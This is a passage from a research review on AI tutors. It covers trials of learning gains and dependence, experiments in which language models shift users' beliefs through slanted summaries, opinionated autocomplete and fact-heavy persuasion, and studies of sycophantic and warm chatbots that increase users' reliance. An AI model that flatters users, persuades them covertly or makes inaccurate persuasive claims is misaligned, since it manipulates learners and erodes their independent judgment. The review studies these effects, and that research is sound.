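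*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human ones. In the study, 2,383 students took a test modeled on the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam, and later took a second one. Between the tests, some students spent an hour with a human tutor on a video call, some spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors in a text chat, and a control group watched educational videos on unrelated subjects. None of them had help on the second test.

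The AI tutors raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did. Their average gain was 0.6 points below that of the human tutors, and the data are compatible with anything from 2.2 points below to 1.0 above. The researchers call two kinds of tutoring equivalent if they differ by less than 0.25 SD, or about four points. That margin is generous when the whole benefit is about six points, and the results on the verbal questions alone did not meet it. One of the AI tutors cost about seven cents per session, against $75 an hour for a person, which makes the result relevant to Bloom's problem. But the control group watched unrelated videos instead of studying for the test, so the experiment does not rule out that an hour with a good practice book would be just as useful as an hour with an AI tutor.

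### Longer trials in schools and universities

The Gemini trial in Sierra Leone found a gain close to that of human tutoring. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that, among 1,763 pupils, scores on unaided tests rose by 0.258 SD more in classrooms with the tutor than in the others. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Teachers introduced each lesson, put pupils in pairs to work with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%.

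Pupils who started stronger gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 SD for each SD of starting ability. If that relationship holds across the range, a pupil one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and a pupil one SD below average gained about 0.06 SD. Google suspects that motivation and reading ability limited the weaker pupils' gains.

The longest trial found a much smaller effect. Oreopoulos and Low worked for two school years with 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily remedial sessions. Randomly chosen grades used these sessions for Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo, which had instructions to coach pupils and withhold answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other software. Over a year, the grades with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD more on the district's benchmark test.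 The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part for the whole second year.

Khan Academy exercises produce about the same gain per hour of practice without AI. Pupils' limited use of Khanmigo may explain why it added so little. In the message logs, the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore mainly evidence about supervised exercises.

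A study at the University of Maryland found much lower grades in courses with an AI study assistant. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues (2026), a different team from Grace Liu's, randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course websites for one semester. The courses had 2,379 students. Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Participation on the course website, such as discussion posts and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower. A conference version, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, reports a grade loss of 0.29 SD across all the courses, with weaker statistical evidence. First-generation students lost more than twice as much as the others.

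But *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only 15% of the students with access used the assistant at all. If the whole loss of 0.29 SD occurred among these students, they would have had to lose an average of 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) notes that about 40% of the users had only one session, and argues that readers could reasonably dismiss the findings as implausible.

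Access to the assistant could still have affected students who never opened it. An official AI tool on the course website might have encouraged them to use ChatGPT more freely, for example. The instructors who received the assistant may also have happened to grade more strictly, which random assignment cannot rule out with only 15 instructors on each side. The trial is a good reason to test a tool before releasing it to a whole university, as Maryland did, but poor evidence of what happens to students who use an AI tutor regularly.

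Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found a learning gain among 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses. Instructors designed their own AI tools with technical support from the researchers, who randomly assigned each class to start using them at once or a term later. The researchers measured learning with exams that students took without AI, usually on paper under supervision, and compared each class with its own results from previous years. Scores rose by 0.26 SD when each class counted equally and by 0.32 SD when each student did. The first figure has a wide range, from 0.02 to 0.51 SD.

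The tools included coaches that asked questions, exam practice, and role-play with simulated clients. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem before getting an answer. The trial was too small to show which of these tools worked. Participation and course ratings did not change detectably.

| Trial | Learners and length | Who controlled the help | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
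| Turkish high school | Nearly 1,000 pupils, four sessions | Pupils; one version withheld answers | Unaided exam | 17% lower with ordinary GPT-4; no difference with the guarded version |
| Grace Liu and colleagues | 1,222 adults, 10–15 minutes | Participants | Unaided problems, immediately | 6 to 17 percentage points lower |
| Chess clubs | Over 200 students, three months | Software alone, or software and students | Chess performance, retested weeks later | Improved by 64% with software control, 30% with student control |
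| Fischer and colleagues | 334 students, 25 minutes | Students; one group had to wait | Unaided test, immediately | +0.34 SD with free access; no clear gain after a wait |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 students, one hour | AI or human tutor, with students free to ask | Unaided test, immediately | About 6 points above unrelated videos; similar to human tutors |
| Google | 1,763 pupils, eight weeks | Teachers | Unaided test | +0.26 SD |
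| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial pupils in 18 schools, two years | Pupils; the tutor withheld answers | Unaided test | +0.06 to 0.08 SD per year |
| Jing Liu and colleagues | 2,379 students, one semester | Students; direct answers by default | Course grades, including coursework | −0.37 SD in matched courses |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students, one term or more | Instructors | Unaided exams | +0.26 SD |

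### Why the results conflict

Whether the AI gives answers explains part of the pattern. In Turkey, ordinary GPT-4 did harm but the guarded version did not, and the chess students improved less when they could ask for the best move. But the Berlin students did best with no restrictions. The difference may be that they had nothing to copy. A pupil who gets the answer to a fraction problem has nothing left to practice on it, while a student who asks about a confusing paragraph still has to read and understand the chapter. Withholding answers also seems better at preventing a loss than at producing a gain, since neither the guarded tutor in Turkey nor Khanmigo in Tennessee clearly did better than practice without AI.

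Teachers were heavily involved in two of the trials with clear gains, in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities. In Maryland, instructors received a finished tool, and only two of them had it set to guide students toward an answer at the end of the semester. But these comparisons cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the teaching around it. An instructor who spends weeks designing role-play exercises might improve a course even if students played all the parts, and neither of the trials with heavy teacher involvement included teachers who redesigned their lessons without AI. *StudentBench* found gains without a teacher, although only for an hour. Over several weeks, teachers may matter mostly because they get pupils to do the work.

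Getting pupils to use a tutor is difficult. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half of the pupils assigned to use it on their own never did, despite having session time set aside, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Human helpers added only one to four minutes. Low use pulls the average effect toward zero, which fits the small gain in Tennessee but not the large loss in Maryland. A trial with little use also can't show that a tutor is safe. The Tennessee results don't rule out that Khanmigo creates dependence, because most of the pupils hardly talked to it.

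Selection can bias comparisons between users and non-users in either direction. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Jing Liu, in which 6,000 Arizona middle schoolers had access to an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less, but more motivated pupils may simply practice more. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports that among about 26,000 Chinese students, AI users had 20% lower exam scores than non-users, but students who were already struggling may have been more likely to turn to AI. Random assignment protects the main results of the trials in the table from this problem, but not the comparison between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

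An AI assistant can appear to help students learn if they are assessed only on work done with it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 students in a course on mathematical proof, about half of whom got early access to an AI assistant. Their homework scores, with the assistant available, were 2.6 points higher than those of the students still waiting for access. On a midterm exam without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower after adjustment for earlier exam results, though that difference could be due to chance.

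*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with predicting unaided performance. The researchers gave 124 adults logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some of them could buy correct clues. Each puzzle was worth one point, and each clue was priced at less than a fifth of a point. Performance during that period overestimated how well people who bought clues later did alone, and slightly underestimated it for people who bought none. People who spent more of their time on each puzzle before asking for help improved more. The number of clues they bought did not predict improvement once the researchers accounted for that time and for initial ability. Participants chose when to ask, so the extra time may partly reflect how determined they were.

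Maryland's final grades reflect a mix of aided and unaided performance, because they can include coursework that students did with any chatbot. They can also include points for participation, which fell sharply. The 19-university trial counted only exams taken without AI. The two trials may therefore disagree partly because they measured different things, though it is impossible to say how much of the disagreement this explains.

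### Test scores and independence

A gain on an unaided exam is good evidence that learners can do more of what the exam covers. It does not show that they would try without the tutor if they had the choice, because they have no tutor to turn to during the exam. Of these trials, only Grace Liu's experiments measured willingness directly, using a skip button on three problems at the end of a short session.

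On an exam, someone else also chooses the question. The fourteen-year-old who gets every essay outline from his tutor might do well on a test about the end of the war with Japan, and even on a set essay whose outline he remembered, without having learned to decide for himself which considerations matter. The trials mostly used mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, which require little of this ability.

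A pupil can also get better at one subject while becoming more dependent on the tutor to learn the next. Suppose a girl learns fractions with an AI tutor and scores 0.3 SD above her classmates on the test. If she then needs the tutor to learn algebra, while her classmates can learn it from a book, the fractions test will not reveal this. None of the trials gave learners a new topic to study alone. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help within a structured practice program may have improved scores on a delayed test, but mainly on the exercise pupils had already practiced.

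A lower exam score doesn't prove that learners have become dependent. The pupils in Turkey who had used ordinary GPT-4 may have only missed a few hours of useful practice, which they could make up the following week. A lasting habit of asking for help would be more serious. The chess experiment comes closest to showing one, since the students asked for more help as the months went on even though they knew it slowed their progress. But the experiment lasted three months, and nobody has tracked how such a habit develops in a child who keeps the same tutor for years.

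## Estimating how far a tutor can move beliefs and values

The trials of AI tutors tested skills such as mathematics and chess but did not measure whether learners' opinions changed. Estimates of belief change therefore have to come from other research, mostly experiments in which adults read text written by a language model or chat with one for a few minutes. Studies of textbooks and professors give some idea of the effects of longer teaching.

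### History summaries with a slant nobody requested

The experiment closest to ordinary teaching used short history texts. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 American adults read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a series of student protests in 1968 that demanded courses on the history and culture of students of color. They randomly assigned each person to read either summaries from Wikipedia or one of three versions written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced.

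For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher, much as a tutor's system prompt might. For the other two, they used survey data to give the model liberal or conservative opinions before it wrote. All three versions were factually accurate. After each summary, participants gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

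Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57. This difference of 0.14 SD would move a reader from the middle of the Wikipedia group to about its 56th percentile. The liberal summaries moved opinion 0.28 SD in the same direction, and the conservative summaries moved it 0.13 SD in the opposite direction.

The default result is an example of latent framing, since GPT-4o's facts were right and nobody had asked it to take a side. Its default responses leaned the same way on a wide range of similar events, even when the researchers removed the instruction to act as a historian.

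The 0.14 SD is a difference between the default summaries and Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own. The estimate is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they could not detect an effect of the default summaries in any group, and a further analysis moderately favored no effect. The liberal version shifted opinions in all three groups, while the conservative version clearly did so only among conservatives. The experiment covered two events and one model, and it measured opinions straight after reading, so it cannot show whether the changes lasted until the next day.

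### Moral judgments after two weeks

In two small experiments, researchers followed up with their participants. Both used a chatbot set up to push people in a chosen direction, so the results show how much a tutor could influence learners if it were designed to, and probably overstate how much an ordinary tutor influences them by accident.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (*deontological*) and one that reasoned from overall consequences (*utilitarian*). Participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models, chosen at random, and gave a judgment after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The final sample was 124 people.

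The researchers scored the answers with *process dissociation*, which compares two kinds of dilemma. In ten dilemmas, harming someone leads to the better overall result, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, the harm achieves too little to be worth it, so both rules and consequences favor rejecting it. Suppose a participant rejects the harm in five of the ten conflicting dilemmas and in nine of the other ten. Her utilitarian score is how much the consequences change her rejection rate, 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. Her deontological score is the rate at which she rejects the harm when consequences do not decide her answer, 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

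Each model raised the inclination it was built around and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in deontological inclination and 0.98 SD in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73 SD, or 59% and 74% of their initial size. These effects are large, but the participants had discussed every dilemma on the test and could have repeated answers they remembered.

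A second experiment, with 274 Americans, suggests that the influence went beyond the dilemmas. After the discussions, participants rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia, which the chatbots had not been set up to discuss. People who had talked with the rule-based model had stronger deontological inclinations than a control group, and people with stronger deontological inclinations were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian model had no comparable effect. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to chatbots but could not randomly assign their inclinations, so this analysis assumes that nothing else about the participants explains the link between their inclinations and their votes. If the analysis is right, an ethics course that always uses one kind of reasoning could affect a pupil's opinion of vaccine mandates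 without mentioning them.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change the rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 about two weeks later, when 47 people returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, but only 26 people had given any rating low enough to be in that comparison.

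Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the further changes were too small to distinguish from chance, so it is safer to say that the effects did not measurably fade. Another difficulty is that the chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below, and unusually high or low ratings tend to drift toward the middle on a second try anyway. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because their ratings already averaged about 5.5, and any upward and downward drift would have canceled out. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled the problem out. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people did not notice the persuasion, though they do not seem to have asked participants directly.

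### Suggestions while writing

Pupils also use AI to write, and a tutor that helps with an essay can influence how a pupil states her own opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favor one answer. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

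*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing. As some of them typed, a language model suggested phrases of about 24 words in favor of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Their opinions were then nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. The default summaries in Shu's experiment moved opinion by a tenth of a point, also on a five-point scale, but they were not meant to argue for a side.

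People who read the model's arguments as a list before writing shifted their opinions less than people who wrote with the assistant, so something about writing alongside the suggestions mattered beyond the arguments themselves. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to match it, but the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of assistant users who never accepted a suggestion.

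In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them, and warning them about its bias made no difference. The researchers did not test whether the shifts lasted.

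A student's writing can also pick up a slant from an AI assistant without any evidence that the student believes it. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 undergraduates wrote career plans for fictional graduates whose biographies were identical except for name and pronouns. A computer program then measured the share of sentences that described the graduate as driven and independent. Without AI, the share was about 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. With a model set up to follow gender stereotypes, the gap was 24 points, and nearly all of the increase came from women being described as less driven. With a model told to consider only skills and experience, the gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. So an AI assistant can apparently also remove a slant that students would have introduced themselves.

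### Deliberate political persuasion

The largest experiments by far are on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which moved their ratings by 9.4 points when averaged across versions of the experiment.

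The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The extra claims were often wrong. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

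Tailoring the arguments to the listener added less than half a point. This is mildly reassuring about tutors that keep a record of the learner. But the models had only a participant's stated opinion, her explanation of it and, in some versions, a few facts such as age and party, while a tutor's record could eventually contain far more.

In a later series of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinion further than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human writer's length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both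 kinds were about equally persuasive.

These results matter for teaching because a good tutor also gives a lot of information quickly. A tutor that supplied six facts favoring one side and one fact against it would be using the most effective method in these experiments, even if it never argued for that side. The pupil would probably also feel, perhaps rightly, that she had learned a lot.

The effects fade at rates that differ widely between experiments. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would have remained after ten months. The two experiments used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of a shift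 disappears early and a small part lasts much longer.

Changes in feelings may fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical Republican. Straight afterwards, they felt 0.46 SD warmer toward Republicans than people who had chatted about cats and dogs, but a week later the difference was 0.05 SD. Combining this experiment with an earlier one put the difference after a week at 0.12 SD, still a steep drop.

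| Study | Outcome | Time until the retest | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth toward the other party | One week | 11% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral inclinations | Two weeks | 59% and 74% |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of immoral acts | About two weeks | No detectable loss |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | One month | 36% to 42% |
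| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | Five to ten months | 14% |

The two experiments with the best persistence were also the smallest, and both retested people on the very cases they had discussed.

### Textbooks and professors

Schools have tried to shape beliefs for much longer than any chatbot experiment has run. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new textbooks openly intended to influence young people's political views. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) estimates their effect by comparing provinces that switched in different years. Suppose one province switched in 2005 and another in 2007. Pupils who started in 2004 used the old books in both provinces, while those who started in 2005 used the new books only in the first. If views changed more between those two year groups in the first province than in the second,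 the new curriculum is the likely cause.

The study surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum trusted government officials more, were more skeptical of free markets, and held different views on democracy and political participation, all roughly as the government had wanted. The evidence on whether they behaved differently was mixed. The students had already finished high school when they answered, so the effect outlasted the lessons.

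The reform also changed the university entrance exam, so pupils had a strong reason to learn the new material. Students at Peking University had presumably learned it better than most. Some may have given the approved answer on the survey without believing it. Even so, this is the best available evidence that years of teaching with a consistent slant can change what young people say they believe.

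American professors seem to have much less influence. *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* confirms that professors at 33 state universities lean Democratic, and uses student transcripts from one of them to test whether that matters. A course's instructor often changes from term to term, more or less by chance from the student's point of view, so the researchers could compare students who had a Democrat with those who did not. They found no effect on the students' partisanship. Students did become more liberal during college, whatever their major.

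In *I think my professor is a democrat*, Woessner and Kelly-Woessner found that students in political science courses could tell which party their professor supported. The students drifted toward the Democrats over the semester, but this drift was unrelated to the professor's own politics.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Party loyalty is a coarse measure and might miss a change of opinion about strikes. The professors in these studies were also teaching adults. A professor has a student for one course among many, and the next professor may lean the other way. The Chinese reform changed what every teacher in a province taught and what the exam rewarded. An AI tutor that taught one child most subjects for years would have a reach closer to the curriculum's, but a slant that nobody had designed would be weaker and less consistent than a government's.

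### Whether children are easier to influence

An experiment with robots provides some evidence that children are more open than adults to influence from machines. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues adapted a test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people say aloud which of several lines matches another in length. Children aged seven to nine got 87% of the answers right when they were alone. When three small humanoid robots sat with them and all gave the same wrong answer, the children got 75% right, and about three-quarters of their mistakes matched what the robots had said. Adults went along with a group of people who gave wrong answers, but not with the robots.

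This experiment measured public conformity on a question with an obvious answer. A child who repeated the robots' wrong answer may still have known which line was longer. The pressure also came from three robots, whereas a tutor works alone. The result makes it risky to assume that children resist machines as well as adults do, but it provides little evidence about whether children's opinions would change.

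There are other reasons to think children might be easier to persuade than adults, and reasons to think they might be harder. Children usually know less about a disputed issue, and the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among adults who knew little about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). But a fast stream of facts is persuasive only if the reader can follow it, and many ten-year-olds would not read 300 words about housing policy. Children's opinions might also change easily and then change back just as easily.

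The AI experiments on history, morality, writing and politics all used adults, and the youngest groups were university students. This is understandable, since few parents would agree to an experiment designed to change their child's morals, but it means nobody has measured how far an AI tutor shifts a twelve-year-old's beliefs in one lesson. The students in the Chinese study used their textbooks as teenagers, so the textbook evidence is more relevant to young learners than any of the AI evidence.

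### Adding up small shifts

A shift of 0.14 SD would hardly matter if it happened once. Whether it matters over a year of lessons depends on how much of it survives from one lesson to the next. Suppose that each lesson shifts a view by *s*, and that a share *r* of the total shift so far survives until the following lesson. After two lessons the learner has moved by *s* + *rs*, after three by *s* + *rs* + *r*²*s*, and after *n* lessons by

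*s* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*).

This estimate sets *s* at 0.14, the figure for the default history summaries. If half of the accumulated shift survives from each lesson to the next, 30 lessons would produce a total shift of about 0.28 SD, moving an average learner to the 61st percentile. If 90% survives, the total would be 1.34 SD, moving that learner to about the 91st percentile.

The total also levels off at *s* / (1 − *r*), which is 0.28 SD in the first case and 1.40 SD in the second. Under these assumptions, a learner reaches nearly the full effect within 30 lessons, and further years add little. When the lessons stop, the shift fades at the same rate as it did between lessons.

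The calculation makes three assumptions that each push the total too high. The first is that there is no limit to how far a view can move, but somebody who already agrees strongly can't move much further. The second is that nothing pushes the other way, although most children have parents, classmates and other teachers who disagree with the tutor about something. The third is that every lesson has the same slant on the same question. A real history course covers a strike one week and a treaty the next, so 30 lessons might each shift a different opinion slightly. Those shifts would add up only if the slants influenced some broader outlook, as the moral dilemmas in Lyu's second experiment seem to have done.

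The measured rates of fading give a wide range of estimates. In the experiment on warmth, 11% of the effect survived a week. At that rate, 30 weekly lessons give 0.16 SD, hardly more than one lesson. Political opinions kept about 40% of the effect over a month, which is about 80% per week if they fade steadily. At that rate, 30 weekly lessons give about 0.70 SD, and 30 daily lessons give 2.8 SD. A shift of 2.8 SD would put the average learner beyond nearly everyone in a control group, which is hard to believe, so the assumptions must fail somewhere before that point.

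The assumption that shifts fade steadily may be wrong. If most of a shift disappears early and the rest stays, as the two political studies suggest, the part that stays matters most over the years. If 14% of each shift never faded, thirty lessons would leave a lasting shift of 0.59 SD, and the total would keep growing with every lesson instead of leveling off. Nobody knows whether the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found after five to ten months would remain after five years.

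Repetition could also change *s*. A learner may learn to discount a tutor's slant, or may come to trust the tutor more. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) felt closer to a chatbot and thought it more competent with each session, which suggests trust could grow. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some data for studying it, from 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI in four waves.

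Persistence is therefore the quantity to measure when estimating how an AI tutor changes beliefs over years. Doubling the shift per lesson doubles the total, but raising the surviving share from 50% to 90% multiplies it by almost five. A survey at the end of a lesson cannot show how much of the shift will last. Researchers would have to ask the same learners again after a week, a month and a year, preferably while some are still taking lessons and others have stopped.

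## What weeks of repeated use do to trust and reliance

A tutor's influence over years depends partly on whether the learner comes to trust it more and turn to it sooner. Most of the persuasion experiments involved only one conversation, so they cannot show whether this happens. A few teams have followed the same adults through repeated conversations with a chatbot, though none of the chatbots was a tutor and most of the conversations were about personal matters. Most of these teams randomly varied some feature of the chatbot or the conversation, so it is possible to tell what people were responding to.

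### Repetition and memory

A tutor that remembers a learner might win more trust than one that forgets her. *Tailored to you*, a study by Google DeepMind researchers, tested this with 992 adults, who asked a language model for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used a model that remembered nothing from day to day. For the second group, the model received a summary of the earlier conversations, and for the third, a profile drawn from a questionnaire that participants had filled in beforehand.

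Closeness and perceived competence rose in all three groups, closeness by about 0.15 points a day from an average of roughly 4. People also found the chatbot more useful with each session and became more willing to follow its advice. Participants noticed the personalization, but it did not detectably change how fast closeness or perceived competence grew, so repetition is the more likely cause. But every group used a chatbot, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

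Memory may have affected behavior slightly. At the end of the week, participants proposed alternative uses for a household object and could use suggestions from the AI. The memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions than the group without personalization, by 0.17 SD, but no more of the impossible ones. The rate at which its members revealed personal details also grew faster. Both differences come from a large set of exploratory analyses, so either could be due to chance.

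In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested memory for longer. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and gave only some of the chatbots access to earlier chats. People rated how much their chatbot remembered at 84 out of 100 if it had this access and 33 if it did not. Yet memory did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had little effect on attachment. These two trials give little support to the argument in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) that a chatbot's memory can increase people's attachment to it, although a tutor could collect much more about a learner over years than a chatbot can in a few weeks.

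The trials give conflicting evidence on whether trust keeps growing. Over the month in Britain, ratings of helpfulness stayed about level, and ratings of feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. The rise in perceived competence over five days may only reflect people getting used to a new chatbot. But Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that American adults felt slightly more understood over three weeks, even though their chatbot kept no memory of past conversations. The two trials used different models, and some of the British participants spent the month debating government policy, which may explain part of the difference.

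### Warm, agreeable and challenging chatbots

A chatbot's manner had clearer effects than its memory did. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They used a *steering vector*, which strengthens or weakens a single pattern in the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and life experiences, and acted invested in the relationship.

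In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and scored 3 points higher on reliance, which meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on what it told them. They did not rate the warm versions as more helpful.

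About 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while growing sadder at the end of each week's conversations. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. People became most attached to the moderately warm version, while the warmest one put them off. Measured the same way, the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than the moderately warm version.

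Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the chatbot agreed with users instead of how warm it was. They recruited 1,400 American adults and analyzed data from 1,364. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks, and a fourth group had no chatbot. One version of the model affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged the user's reasoning. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that agreement could do some harm.

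People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. This shift in preference appeared early and then held steady. Most of it seems to have come from feeling understood, since the sycophantic version did not leave people more certain of their views than the neutral one did. Users of the sycophantic version also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice and were 0.20 SD less satisfied with their real social lives, although they spent no less time with other people.

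In a separate experiment, the same team let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best. People who chose the challenging style were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So if learners could choose their tutor's style, many would probably pick the one that agrees with them.

All of these participants were adults. The best evidence on minors comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), which recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each parent and child read two short conversations, written by a language model, in which a pupil complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the *relational* version, the chatbot says it cares and will always be there. In the *transparent* version, it is kind but mentions AI has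 no feelings, and speaks in general terms about what students experience.

| Adolescents' rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

More adolescents preferred the relational style than the transparent one, while parents were more likely than their children to prefer the transparent style. Kim and colleagues say adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but average helpfulness differed more between the styles than trust did. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the rest. By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy affected adults with weaker social ties more than others.

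The adolescents read someone else's conversation in one sitting, so their ratings are first impressions. The British adults' first impressions also favored warmth, but much of that advantage was gone within a month. Nobody has tested whether it would also fade for twelve-year-olds.

### What the conversations are about

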